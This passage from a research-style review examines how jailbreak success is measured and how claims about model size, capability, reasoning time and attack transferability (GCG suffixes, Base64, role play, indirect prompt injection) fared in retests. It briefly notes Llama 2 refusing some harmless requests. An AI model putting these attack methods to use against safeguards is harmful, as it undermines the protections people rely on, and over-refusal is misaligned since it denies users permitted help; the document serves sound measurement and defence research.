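# Predictions about what makes AI models easy to jailbreak, and how they fared in later tests

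## How jailbreaks are measured and when a prediction counts as failed

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they can do in pretraining, by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. That collection includes material on fraud, weapons and drugs, so developers add safety training, which is meant to make the model decline certain requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its safety training should make it refuse. Users were sharing jailbreaks for ChatGPT on social media soon after its release in late 2022, and a research field developed around them.

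Researchers have published general claims about how a model's size, the language of the request, and the length of the prompt affect how easy the model is to jailbreak, and about whether an attack built on one model also works on another. Many of these claims began as plausible but untested beliefs. Later studies tested them, with mixed results. Those results need careful reading, because the same set of model responses can give a high or a low success rate depending on how researchers count successes.

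### What a test consists of

In safety training, people or another model usually compare candidate answers, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a refusal mechanism, by which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. Developers often add separate filters around the model, but refusal itself is a learned tendency in the same network that produces all its other answers. The model can comply with a harmful request on one try and refuse it on the next.

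A test needs a set of harmful requests, an attack that rewrites them, a target model and a judge that decides whether each response counts as a success. In *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an attacker who wants an on-topic answer to a prompt P submits a modified prompt P′ to get it.

A current example is the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from a consortium that builds AI benchmarks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues sent 264 requests across eleven kinds of harm to eight models with public weights, first as written and then rewritten by known attacks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Without the unattacked baseline, a reader would attribute the whole 18.65% to the attacks. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. Maple and colleagues cannot yet tell whether those models recognised the attacks, failed to understand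 the rewritten prompts, or produced answers that the judge could not read.

A jailbreak test can give misleading results if some of its requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 "harmful" requests from a large published comparison of jailbreaks. They found questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully, which a model could answer without violating any reasonable reading of a provider's policy. Between 31% and 52% of the 160 requests had "succeeded" without any attack.

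### Attack success rate and the number of attempts

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR). The name suggests the share of attacks that work, but as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, it normally gives the share of *requests* on which the attacker got through. When the attacker has K attempts at each request, the usual definition is:

ASR = (requests with at least one success in K attempts) ÷ (all requests)

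K does a lot of work in this definition. Suppose one attempt at a given request succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, and the chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that succeeds on 1% of attempts. The chance that 90 attempts all fail is 0.99^90, or about 0.40, so an attacker who tries 90 times gets through about 60% of the time, even though the attack is no stronger.

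The formula assumes independent attempts and a fixed p, but neither assumption is reliable. Many attacks adjust each attempt based on earlier failures, so their attempts are not independent. Requests also differ in difficulty. If half of them have p = 2% and the other half can never succeed, the average p is still 1%, but 90 attempts now give an ASR of about 42%. For this reason, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) lets p vary between requests and estimates its distribution.

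Published comparisons have had this problem. In one described by Chouldechova and colleagues, a new method scored 89% and an established rival 31%, but the new method had 392 sampled responses per request in which to find a success, and the rival had one. If each try had a 1% chance of success, 392 tries would produce at least one success 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues then gave Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta, the 160 requests above with no jailbreak, drawing 50 responses to each at a raised randomness setting. The ASR was 83%. Some of that must come from the poor requests, since this model had already answered 31% of them on a single try in the original comparison. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 50 plainly harmful requests, 100 responses each and an ordinary randomness setting. A strict judge found at least one success on 50% of the requests,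 and an informal reading by hand put the figure at about 42%. Since repeating a request can succeed without a jailbreak, an attack that uses many attempts has to do better than repetition before its success can be credited to the attack.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter rule, counting a request as broken only if *all* K attempts succeed. For a fixed p, this happens with probability p^K. An attack that works 90% of the time would almost certainly succeed at least once in ten tries, but it would succeed on all ten only about 35% of the time. The stricter rule is useful for judging whether an attack is dependable, but the usual rule is better when even a single leak is a concern.

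### Two ways of judging the same answer

The earliest automated judges used keyword judging, which counts a response as a successful jailbreak if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a fixed list. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reproduces a widely used list, which includes "I'm sorry", "I cannot", and single words such as "unethical" and "illegal". The method takes little compute and anyone can repeat it exactly, but it checks only how an answer is phrased, not whether the answer helps.

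Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, proposed a judge that looks at content. A language model reads the request and the response and fills in a rubric. It sets r to 1 if the response is a refusal and 0 if not, then rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) the response is, each from 1 to 5. The score is:

score = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

Subtracting 2 makes the lowest pair of ratings score zero, and dividing by 8 makes the highest pair score one. A refusal scores zero whatever the other ratings are. Researchers who need a yes-or-no result can set a threshold; Nguyen and colleagues count any score above 0.5 as a success.

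Wei and colleagues use the mild example of a request asking what tools one needs to cut down a stop sign. A model might reply, "Sure! Plan the job first, then choose suitable tools, work carefully and check the result." Keyword judging records a full success because the reply contains no phrase on the list, even though the attacker has learned nothing. Under the rubric, a grader might put r = 0, s = 1 and c = 2, which gives (1 + 2 − 2)/8 = 0.125. Applied strictly, the rubric gives a score of 0, because a response with no specific information that would help the user counts as a refusal (r = 1). Keyword judging can also err the other way, by counting a detailed, usable answer as a failed attack because it ends by noting that the act is illegal.

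Souly and colleagues compared automated scores with human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 1,361 responses. Keyword judging overstated success by 0.484 on average, while the rubric was off by 0.012. Mazeika and colleagues found that, with phrase matching, changing the length at which researchers cut off the model's response could by itself shift the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30%.

Refusal is an even poorer guide to whether a jailbreak worked on newer models. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that rewards a model for helping as far as it safely can, so the model may now give a partial answer to a risky question, with nothing actionable in it. The refusal rate, the share of requests a model declines, can therefore fall without the model becoming more dangerous. Human labelers have tightened their standard accordingly. For the *AI Security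 Leaderboard* (2026), they counted a response as a jailbreak only if its substance served the attacker's original goal, regardless of any disclaimers or compliant-sounding openings.

Content-based judges still make mistakes. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six of them on the same 400 human-labelled responses. StrongREJECT's rubric matched the human label 89.5% of the time, and HarmBench's classifier matched it 88.3% of the time. The judge used by Maple and colleagues did worse on their calibration responses, where it judged 16.4% of the unsafe responses safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. Those error rates cannot have applied to the full benchmark, because they would produce a measured harm rate of at least 37.9% even for a perfectly safe model, and the actual measured rate was 18.65%. Presumably the full run contained many more plain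 refusals, which are easy to judge. A judge's error rate depends on the mix of responses, so a judge that does well on one attack may do badly on another.

Judge errors matter more when an attack gets many attempts at each request. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and the errors are independent, it will flag at least one response in 50 attempts for about 39.5% of requests, even if the attack never works.

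### Two proposed causes

Most later intuitions about exploitability rest on two explanations that Wei and colleagues put forward in 2023.

Wei and colleagues call one explanation for jailbreaks *competing objectives*. Developers train one network to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. These goals usually agree, but a jailbreak can force a choice between them, for instance by instructing the model to open its reply with an agreeable phrase. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it, and a refusal is then unlikely to come next. Wei and colleagues tried this on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, with 32 harmful requests, and it worked on 22% of them. When they replaced the agreeable phrase with a plain greeting, the figure fell to 6%. The greeting is a sensible control, but with 32 requests the difference is seven successes against two.

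*Mismatched generalization* occurs when a model has abilities that its safety training didn't cover. This can happen because pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training does. The standard example is Base64, a way of writing text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 had learned Base64 in pretraining and gave on-topic answers to 34% of the harmful requests in the main Base64 test. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for 3%, and most of its other responses were too confused to classify. People also expected trouble with rare languages and very long prompts, because models might have abilities there that safety training didn't cover.

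If a weakness comes from poor coverage, developers should be able to fix it by extending safety training to the neglected kind of input, and it should fade in later models. Wei and colleagues do not expect more data or a larger model to remove the conflict between competing objectives, because they attribute it to what the training optimises.

They presented both as hypotheses. They had no access to how GPT-4 or Claude was trained, so their confirmation was indirect. They labelled every response by hand but did not score answers for quality or accuracy. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the pair a prominent hypothesis. The ideas are also broad enough to fit almost any successful attack after the fact, so they are useful when someone uses them to predict a weakness and then tests for it.

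### How a claim can fail

Researchers can check a published claim by repeating the study with the same model, data, attack and judge (same-setting replication) or by changing at least one of these (a retest under new conditions). A claim can fail in four ways.

**Later tests do not reproduce the reported attack success rate (ASR).** This does not necessarily discredit the original result, because the replication may be at fault. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) rebuilt published attacks from their papers, and the six with the largest discrepancies fell short of the reported ASR by 16.2% on average. Further work on the code reduced the shortfall to 7.6%, so about half of it had come from small details of prompt structure and retry logic.

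The model stopped refusing, but its responses were too useless to be harmful. For example, when Souly and colleagues repeated a well-known translation attack on GPT-4, they got fluent instructions with no usable content.

A jailbreak that works on one model can fail on another. In tests by Wei and colleagues, one popular role-play jailbreak worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4 but on none to Anthropic's Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against harmful role play.

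**The claim expires.** Some claims were true when they were made but no longer hold, and a safety team that plans around one today will be wrong. Maple and colleagues could not always match the success rates in the original papers. One reason they give is that some attacks are several years old, and the models of the time may have been easier to jailbreak.

These are hard to tell apart when a retest changes everything at once. If an ASR drops from 80% to 20% with a newer model, a stricter judge and fewer attempts, nobody can say which change did it. Retests that vary one thing at a time therefore count for more in the verdicts, which are:

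- *Held*: retests under new conditions find the same effect, and it survives a judge that reads for content.
- *Held in a narrower form*: the effect is real for certain models, attacks or dates, but the original wording went further than that.
- *Failed*: retests contradict the claim, or the effect disappears once someone checks whether the responses were harmful.
- *Unresolved*: the retests are too few, or they conflict for reasons nobody has pinned down.

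A verdict applies to the claim as its authors worded it, since later citations often drop the qualifications.

This report covers only claims that researchers published about what makes models exploitable and that somebody later tested. Requiring a later test skews the selection, because people retest claims that are famous, surprising or easy to check. The share that failed here is therefore a poor estimate of how often intuitions about threats are wrong in general.

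## The 2022 claim that larger models are harder to jailbreak

Researchers usually measure a language model's size by its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. A 7B model has seven billion parameters. Larger models tend to know more and follow instructions more reliably, so they might also recognise harmful requests better. But a more capable model also gives an attacker more abilities to exploit, so greater size could just as easily make a model easier to jailbreak.

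The claim that larger models are harder to jailbreak comes from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic study. Later papers have cited the study as a finding about larger models in general, but its claim was narrower.

### What the 2022 experiment measured

Ganguli and colleagues paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to hold conversations with an AI assistant and try to make it say harmful things, a practice called red-teaming. The workers made 38,961 attempts. They did not know which of twelve models they were talking to. Anthropic had built four types, each at 2.7B, 13B and 52B parameters:

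- a plain language model, with one sample conversation in its prompt so that it would act as an assistant
- a prompted model, with fourteen sample conversations in which the assistant is helpful, honest and harmless
- a rejection-sampling model, which writes sixteen answers and passes on the two that a second model rates least harmful
- a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which learns to write answers that the second model rates highly

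The second model, called a preference model, had learned from the workers' choices. At each turn, they saw two answers and picked the more harmful one.

According to the paper's abstract, "the RLHF models are increasingly difficult to red team as they scale", while the other three types showed a flat trend. The claim therefore covered one of the four model types, and only 7,871 of the attempts were against that type.

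The result also depends on the measure of success. After each conversation, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and these ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type of model. The RLHF trend appeared only in a second measure, the worst score the preference model gave any answer in each conversation. RLHF trains a model to do well on this kind of score, and Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they expected good scores from these models by design. They also paired each RLHF model with a preference model of its own size, so the 52B model had a larger preference model as well as more parameters. Some of the trend may therefore be due to larger models learning the scoring better, rather than being harder for people to attack.

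The workers' ratings are an unreliable check on this because people disagreed about what counted as success. When three reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the conversations, agreement between them and the original worker was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Ganguli and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. For example, about 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attempts, but the main results held after statistically controlling for differences between workers.

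Rejection sampling was the strongest safeguard at every size, and RLHF matched it only at 52B. Because scores with rejection sampling stayed about the same as models grew, a 2.7B model with this safeguard scored roughly as well as a 52B model with RLHF, though often by being evasive, which makes it a less useful assistant. Even in the data behind the claim about size, the choice of safeguard could make up for a nearly twentyfold difference in parameters.

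A year later, Wei and colleagues gave a reason to expect larger models to be easier to jailbreak. If their mismatched generalization hypothesis is right, a more capable model has more abilities that safety training may have missed, such as GPT-4's ability to read Base64.

### The 2024 retest

Mazeika and colleagues tested the claim directly with HarmBench. They ran four attacks on models of 7B to 70B parameters from six families, where a family is a set of models that one developer releases in several sizes. They found no correlation between size and robustness within families, but large differences in robustness between families, and concluded that training data and procedures matter far more than size.

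Mazeika and colleagues tested GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a request. It succeeded against Llama 2 7B Chat 31.8% of the time and against the 13B version 30.2% of the time, so nearly doubling the parameters made almost no difference. They then trained a different 7B model to resist GCG, and the attack succeeded against it only 5.9% of the time. That comparison overstates the general benefit of the training, because the test used the same attack, and the model improved less against attacks that work differently.

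Requests for copyrighted text were an exception, with the ASR rising in the largest models. For other requests, the HarmBench judge counts a clear attempt at the harmful task as a success, even if the model does it badly. For copyright, it checks whether the text appears in the answer. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that small models couldn't reproduce the text even when they tried. A judge that requires a competent answer can therefore make large models look easier to jailbreak simply because they are better at the task.

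HarmBench's 2024 test differed from the 2022 test in almost every way. The 2022 attackers were people improvising in conversation, and they were not very skilled by later standards. Anthropic's staff found role-play attacks that worked on the RLHF model but didn't appear in the workers' data. HarmBench used automated attacks and a collection of known jailbreaks. The 2022 models had all gone through one company's training procedure, while HarmBench tested models from many developers, who may not train each size in the same way. The 2022 test judged attacks by a preference model's score, while HarmBench used a yes-or-no classifier. HarmBench's size comparison also started at 7B, so it couldn't show whether a 3B model is easier to jailbreak than a 7B one.

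The 2024 result is therefore consistent with the 2022 one. It shows that the trend did not carry over to other developers' models and stronger attacks. But Mazeika and colleagues put it under the heading "Robustness is independent of model size", which is a much stronger claim. A model family typically comes in only a few sizes, so a modest trend within one would have been easy to miss.

### Size within a family

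Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tried to separate the effect of size from that of safety training. They trained ten models from the Pythia research family, ranging from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, to sort text into two classes, such as spam and not spam. An attack succeeded if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one. These attacks aren't jailbreaks, but even the smallest models could do most of the tasks, and no person or model had to judge whether an attack had succeeded.

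Size alone made models harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Qwen2.5, a more modern model family from Alibaba, gave similarly mixed results.

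Howe and colleagues also ran one test with real refusals, using harmful questions from StrongREJECT and Alibaba's safety-trained versions of Qwen2.5. Larger models were consistently more robust, from 0.5B up to 14B. Before any attack, the smallest model refused only 55.6% of the questions, while the 3B, 7B and 14B models each refused at least 90%. These early failures did not inflate the trend, because the researchers counted only questions that a model had first refused. This test matches the original 2022 claim most closely because it concerns models with safety training, but it covers only one model family and one main attack.

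They attribute this to larger models learning more from the same amount of safety training. They tested this with adversarial training, in which a developer attacks a model, adds the successful attacks to its training data and repeats the process. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but used more computing power in total because each round took more. Larger models were also more robust when the attack string was moved from the end of the text to just before the end. When the string was moved to the beginning, the training did not reliably help models of any size.

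Howe and colleagues then asked whether attackers or defenders gain more from extra computing power. For each model size, they estimated how much computing power (A) an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after the defender has spent an amount D on adversarial training. The relationship was roughly:

A ≈ c × D^b, with b less than 1

When the defender doubles D, the compute the attacker needs rises by a factor of 2^b, which is less than two. If b were 0.5, the attacker would need only about 41% more. The attacker therefore had the advantage at every model size Howe and colleagues tested. But c was higher for larger models, so attacking them took more compute to begin with. Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually come out ahead if this trend continues, but that extrapolates far beyond their experiments, which used text classifiers with at most about 12 billion parameters.

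In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (late 2026), Pal reported a much steeper effect of size. Pal sent twelve models 400 harmful requests, first as written and then inside published jailbreak templates. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for the two model families with several sizes. The fourth column subtracts all incoherent replies from the template ASR, in case the judge wrongly counted them as successes.

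| Model | Plain request | With template | With template, minus incoherent replies | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 39.7% | Locally, compressed |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 38.9% | Locally, compressed |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 11.2% | Hosted service |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 40.9% | Locally, compressed |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 36.4% | Locally, compressed |
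| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 15.3% | Hosted service |

In the third column, the figures fall steeply with model size in both families. In the fourth, the difference between the 0.5B and 7B Qwen models almost disappears, and nearly all of the remaining drop is between the models Pal ran locally and those on a hosted service. The hosted models weren't compressed in the same way, may have had extra filters, and used different sampling settings. Pal says the decisive check would be to run one model both ways, which the study did not do. The fourth column is a deliberately harsh reading, so size may well explain much of the drop, but this design can't separate the effect of size from the effects of hosting.

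Pal suggests several reasons for the disagreement with HarmBench, including that HarmBench left out very small models. That can't fully explain it, because the attack success rate for Qwen2.5 fell from 51.2% at 7B to 12.6% at 72B, almost exactly the range of sizes HarmBench covered. The type of attack is a more likely explanation, since Pal used fixed templates that anyone can copy, and a developer can train a model to recognise them. The way the models were run could also explain the disagreement.

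Other attacks give different patterns. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tailored its attack to each model and found that the attack success rate both rose and fell as models got larger. It peaked at 14B in Qwen2.5, 9B in the newer Qwen3.5 and 12B in Google's Gemma. The paper warns against interpreting these results as evidence of a size threshold. The Qwen2.5 result is hard to reconcile with the StrongREJECT test, where the 14B model was the most robust in the same family.

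Some studies found larger models easier to jailbreak, which fits the prediction that new abilities bring new weaknesses. *Turning Logic Against Itself* (Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych, 2025) presents an attack that exploits a model's ability to reason. It reports that larger versions were more vulnerable than smaller ones in several model families, including Llama 2 at 7B and 70B. A response counted as harmful only if both GPT-4 and a human evaluator judged it so. Pal cites *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) as finding that GCG's success rate rose from about 33% at 1.5B to 55% at 32B among models that had learned from a larger DeepSeek model. Attacks that fill a long prompt with examples also often work better on larger models.

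The verdict on size within a family is *unresolved*. Some studies found that attack success falls with size, some that it rises, and others found no trend. Nobody has varied the attack, the judge and the training one at a time to find out why the results differ. Both general claims look overconfident. If even one of the upward trends and one of the downward trends is real, then "larger models are harder to jailbreak" and "robustness is independent of model size" are both false as general rules. HarmBench supports only the narrower claim that six families showed no visible trend between 7B and 70B under four attacks. None of these results cover the effect of size when training data is poisoned.

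### Size across families

Size is a poor guide to how easily a model can be jailbroken when comparing models from different developers. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tested seven models of 3B to 14B parameters with 250 prompts each. The two 7B models, Mistral and Qwen2.5, had ASRs of 62.0% and 29.2%. In Pal's tests with templates, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini had an ASR of 25.4% with 3.8B parameters, while Mixtral had 41.0% with 47B. Mixtral still did worse after subtracting incoherent replies. It uses only about 13B of its parameters at a time and is the oldest model in that study, which may explain some of the difference.

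Larger models could still tend, loosely, to be harder to jailbreak. Niloy and Rahaman tested for this with Spearman's rank correlation (ρ), which compares the order of the models by size with their order by ASR. A value of −1 would mean that every larger model was harder to jailbreak, and 0 would mean no relationship. They found ρ = −0.64 with p = 0.12, which means that if size and ASR were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

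Their abstract concludes that size "does not significantly predict" robustness, which is accurate. Their list of contributions drops the word "significantly", and that changes the meaning. A correlation of −0.64 is fairly strong, and the test failed to reach significance because it had only seven models. A standard approximation gives the range of true correlations that would be compatible with the result:

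atanh(ρ) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)

With n = 7, the second term is 1.96 / 2 = 0.98. Since atanh(−0.64) is about −0.76, the range is −1.74 to +0.22, which converts back to correlations from −0.94 to +0.22. The data are therefore compatible with an almost perfect relationship in which larger models are safer, with no relationship, and with a weak one in the opposite direction. Even if the true correlation were exactly −0.64, a study with seven models would find a significant result only about a third of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 17 models. Those models would also have to be reasonably independent, whereas three of the seven here are versions of Llama.

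The correlation also depends on how responses are judged. Niloy and Rahaman used a model to sort responses, and their main ASR counts both fully and partly harmful ones. If only fully harmful responses count, the figures in their table give a correlation of about +0.32 instead of a negative one. That positive value is very weak evidence because the counts are tiny, ranging from one response in 250 for one of the Llama models to 22 for Mistral. But the change in sign is another reason not to rely on the negative correlation, particularly as they had not yet checked their judge against human labels.

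"Larger is safer" has failed as a rule for choosing between developers' models. It is still unclear whether larger models are slightly harder to jailbreak on average. A useful test would need many more models, all tested with the same attacks, settings and judge.

### Capability

Size is only a rough measure of what a model can do, since newer models often outperform much larger old ones. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) instead looked directly at the capability of both the attacking model and its target. They tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target, with 29 different targets, using attacks that imitate human persuasion and role play. They first removed the attacking models' safety training so that these models would not refuse to carry out the attacks. Each attack allowed up to 25 attempts at each of 50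 harmful requests, and one successful attempt was enough to count the request as a success.

They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Better-scoring models were better attackers and, with some exceptions, harder targets. What predicted success was the gap between the two scores. To define the gap, Panfilov and colleagues put each score on a log-odds scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%:

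logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

For a typical target, the fitted relationship was:

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%. Against a target with the same score, where the gap is zero, the formula gives an ASR of about 31%. It gives about 71% against a weaker target that scores 38%, and about 7% against a stronger one that scores 82%. A curve fitted only to Qwen2.5 models also came close to the held-out results for leading closed models from Google and OpenAI, which is better evidence than a correlation within a single set of models.

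A model that stays the same becomes easier to jailbreak as better attackers appear, so its robustness has to be measured again. Panfilov and colleagues recommend doing this whenever someone releases a substantially stronger open model. They also predict that human red-teamers will become less effective once models become more capable than they are. For this prediction, they treat a human as an attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%, although people learn new tricks and share them.

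All three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8B version of Llama 3 were much more robust than their scores would predict, and the researchers left them out when they fitted the typical curve. Llama 2 is known for refusing even some harmless requests, and the Llama 3 model seems to have had adversarial training. So a developer's training choices can outweigh capability, at least for a while, since later Llama models returned to the general trend. Training could also explain part of the trend itself, because the most capable models are usually the newest, and their developers have had more time and money to spend on safety. MMLU-Pro scores can't separate that from capability, and developers rarely publish what they spend on safety training.

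A large public competition found a weaker link between size and robustness. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month in which nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. Agents are models that can use tools, such as email or a shopping site. The agents ran on 22 leading models, all of which failed repeatedly. The paper's abstract reports "limited correlation" between robustness and size, capability or thinking time. The detailed results are less clear-cut, and include a "non-negligible negative correlation" between capability and attack success. The paper plays this down because individual models depart from the pattern. For instance, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but differed a lot in robustness. The paper's discussion of size rests mainly on one comparison, in which GPT-4.5 was about ten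 times larger than GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust.

The two studies disagree less than their abstracts suggest, because a trend can hold despite a few exceptions. They also tested different things. Many of the competition's attacks were indirect prompt injections, which hide instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. These worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks made directly in the chat. To resist them, a model has to work out whose instructions to follow, and general capability may help less with this than with recognising a harmful request. Any advantage better models had also mostly disappeared with repeated attempts. When the organisers replayed the best attacks, a single attempt broke between 20% and 60% of the rules they tested, depending on the model, and ten attempts broke close to 100% for most models.

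The claim that more capable models are harder to jailbreak has held in a narrower form. When another language model uses persuasion-style attacks, the target is harder to jailbreak the more capable it is relative to the attacker. Strong or weak safety training can override this pattern.

### Thinking time

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer. This might make the models harder to jailbreak, because they have more time to notice that something is wrong. Howe et al. and Panfilov et al. both cite Zaremba et al. (2025) as evidence that it does.

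The competition did not confirm that reasoning makes models more robust. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was marginally more robust with reasoning switched on and everything else about the model unchanged. Longer reasoning made a negligible difference to o3-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons, was no more robust than Gemini models that don't, but those models differ in other ways too. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* calls the evidence inconclusive and suggests that extra reasoning may help only when the model uses it to look for attacks.

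Some evidence supports that suggestion. Sachdeva and colleagues tested two defences, one that tells the model to break the request down and look for malicious intent, and another that tells it to consider what harm an answer could do. These cut the success of their attack by about 93% and 95%. They designed both defences against that attack, so the figures probably overstate the benefit against others. But the attack works by exploiting a model's reasoning, so more reasoning isn't automatically safer. What the model reasons about may matter more than how long it reasons. The claim that thinking time alone protects a model is *unresolved*.

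## The 2023 claim that one attack works on many models

An attack transfers when someone develops it on one model and it also works on another. A person with a full copy of a model can search for attacks automatically, using the model's internal calculations as a guide. Outsiders don't have full copies of ChatGPT or Claude, but if attacks transfer, they can develop one on a free public model and use it on a commercial one.

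### What the original paper measured

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG, the attack that HarmBench later ran on models of different sizes. GCG adds a string called a suffix to a request, then changes the suffix piece by piece until the model is likely to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. The model's gradients, which estimate how small changes in the input would affect its output, guide the search. Like the hand-written attack that Wei and colleagues tried on GPT-4, GCG exploits competing objectives, but a computer finds the wording and the suffix is mostly nonsense.

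In the title, *universal* means that a suffix works on many requests, and *transferable* means that it works on many models. To get both, Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes that worked on 25 requests and on two to four small open models at once, all from the Vicuna or Guanaco families. They then tested the suffixes on five commercial models with 388 new requests. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

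| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of two suffixes built on Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| One suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| The three suffixes joined into one | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Any of these four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

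The abstract describes the attacks as "highly transferable, including to black-box, publicly released, production LLMs". That description is fair for GPT-3.5 but plainly wrong for Claude 2. In the last row, the attacker also gets four attempts at each request. For PaLM 2, the researchers drew eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any one of them succeeded, so its 66.0% is based on up to 32 chances per request.

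Other wording in the paper is stronger than its data. The introduction reports "up to 84% success rates at attacking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4", but the highest rate in the table for GPT-4 is 46.9%. A figure caption describes "a single adversarial prompt that consistently circumvents" the safety training of ChatGPT, Claude, Bard and Llama 2, but no row of the table fits that description. The joined suffix was the best single attack on GPT-3.5 and the worst on GPT-4, which often could not interpret such a long string and replied with a request for clarification. The Claude 2 example also needed an extra opening exchange devised by a person.

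### Why researchers expected transfer

For years, attacks built for one image classifier had also worked on others. One explanation was that models trained on similar data learn the same fragile patterns, which usually predict the right answer but fail under small, deliberate changes to the input. If language models also share such patterns, a suffix that exploits one pattern should work on every model that has learned that pattern.

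Zou and colleagues offered a second explanation for their results on GPT-3.5. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, a form of copying called distillation, so an attack on Vicuna was partly an attack on a copy of GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues suggested testing this by distilling other models and checking whether attacks then transferred better.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran a version of that test on open models. They first sent 10,329 jailbreak prompts to 20 models, drew ten responses to each and scored them with StrongREJECT's judge. To measure how alike two models were, they took 10,000 ordinary prompts and found, for each one, the 100 others that a model represents most similarly. They then compared these neighbour lists:

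similarity = (neighbour pairs found in both models) ÷ (neighbour pairs found in either model)

A jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another fairly well whenever the two models were very similar, but the results were mixed for less similar pairs.

That was only a correlation, so Angell and colleagues tested the effect of making some models more similar. In three pairs, they trained one model on the other's answers to 52,000 ordinary instructions, along with some of its own refusals so that it would keep its safety training. The training data included none of the other model's answers to harmful requests, but jailbreaks transferred better from the trained model to the other after this training. This is good evidence for the distillation explanation, at least among open models.

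Similarity can't be the whole explanation, because it is the same in both directions and transfer is not. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used GCG to build 10,000 suffixes on each of four models. Suffixes built on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen2.5 than the other way round, and Llama 3.2 was the harder of the two to jailbreak. The team, which included one of the authors of the 2023 paper, also looked inside the models. They computed a "refusal direction" v, the average internal state on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. If a is the model's state on a request and a′ its state once the suffix is added, then:

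push = a·v − a′·v

Suffixes that moved the model further from the state associated with refusal were more likely to transfer. Similarity in meaning between two requests was a poor predictor of whether a suffix built for one would work on the other.

### The 2024 retest

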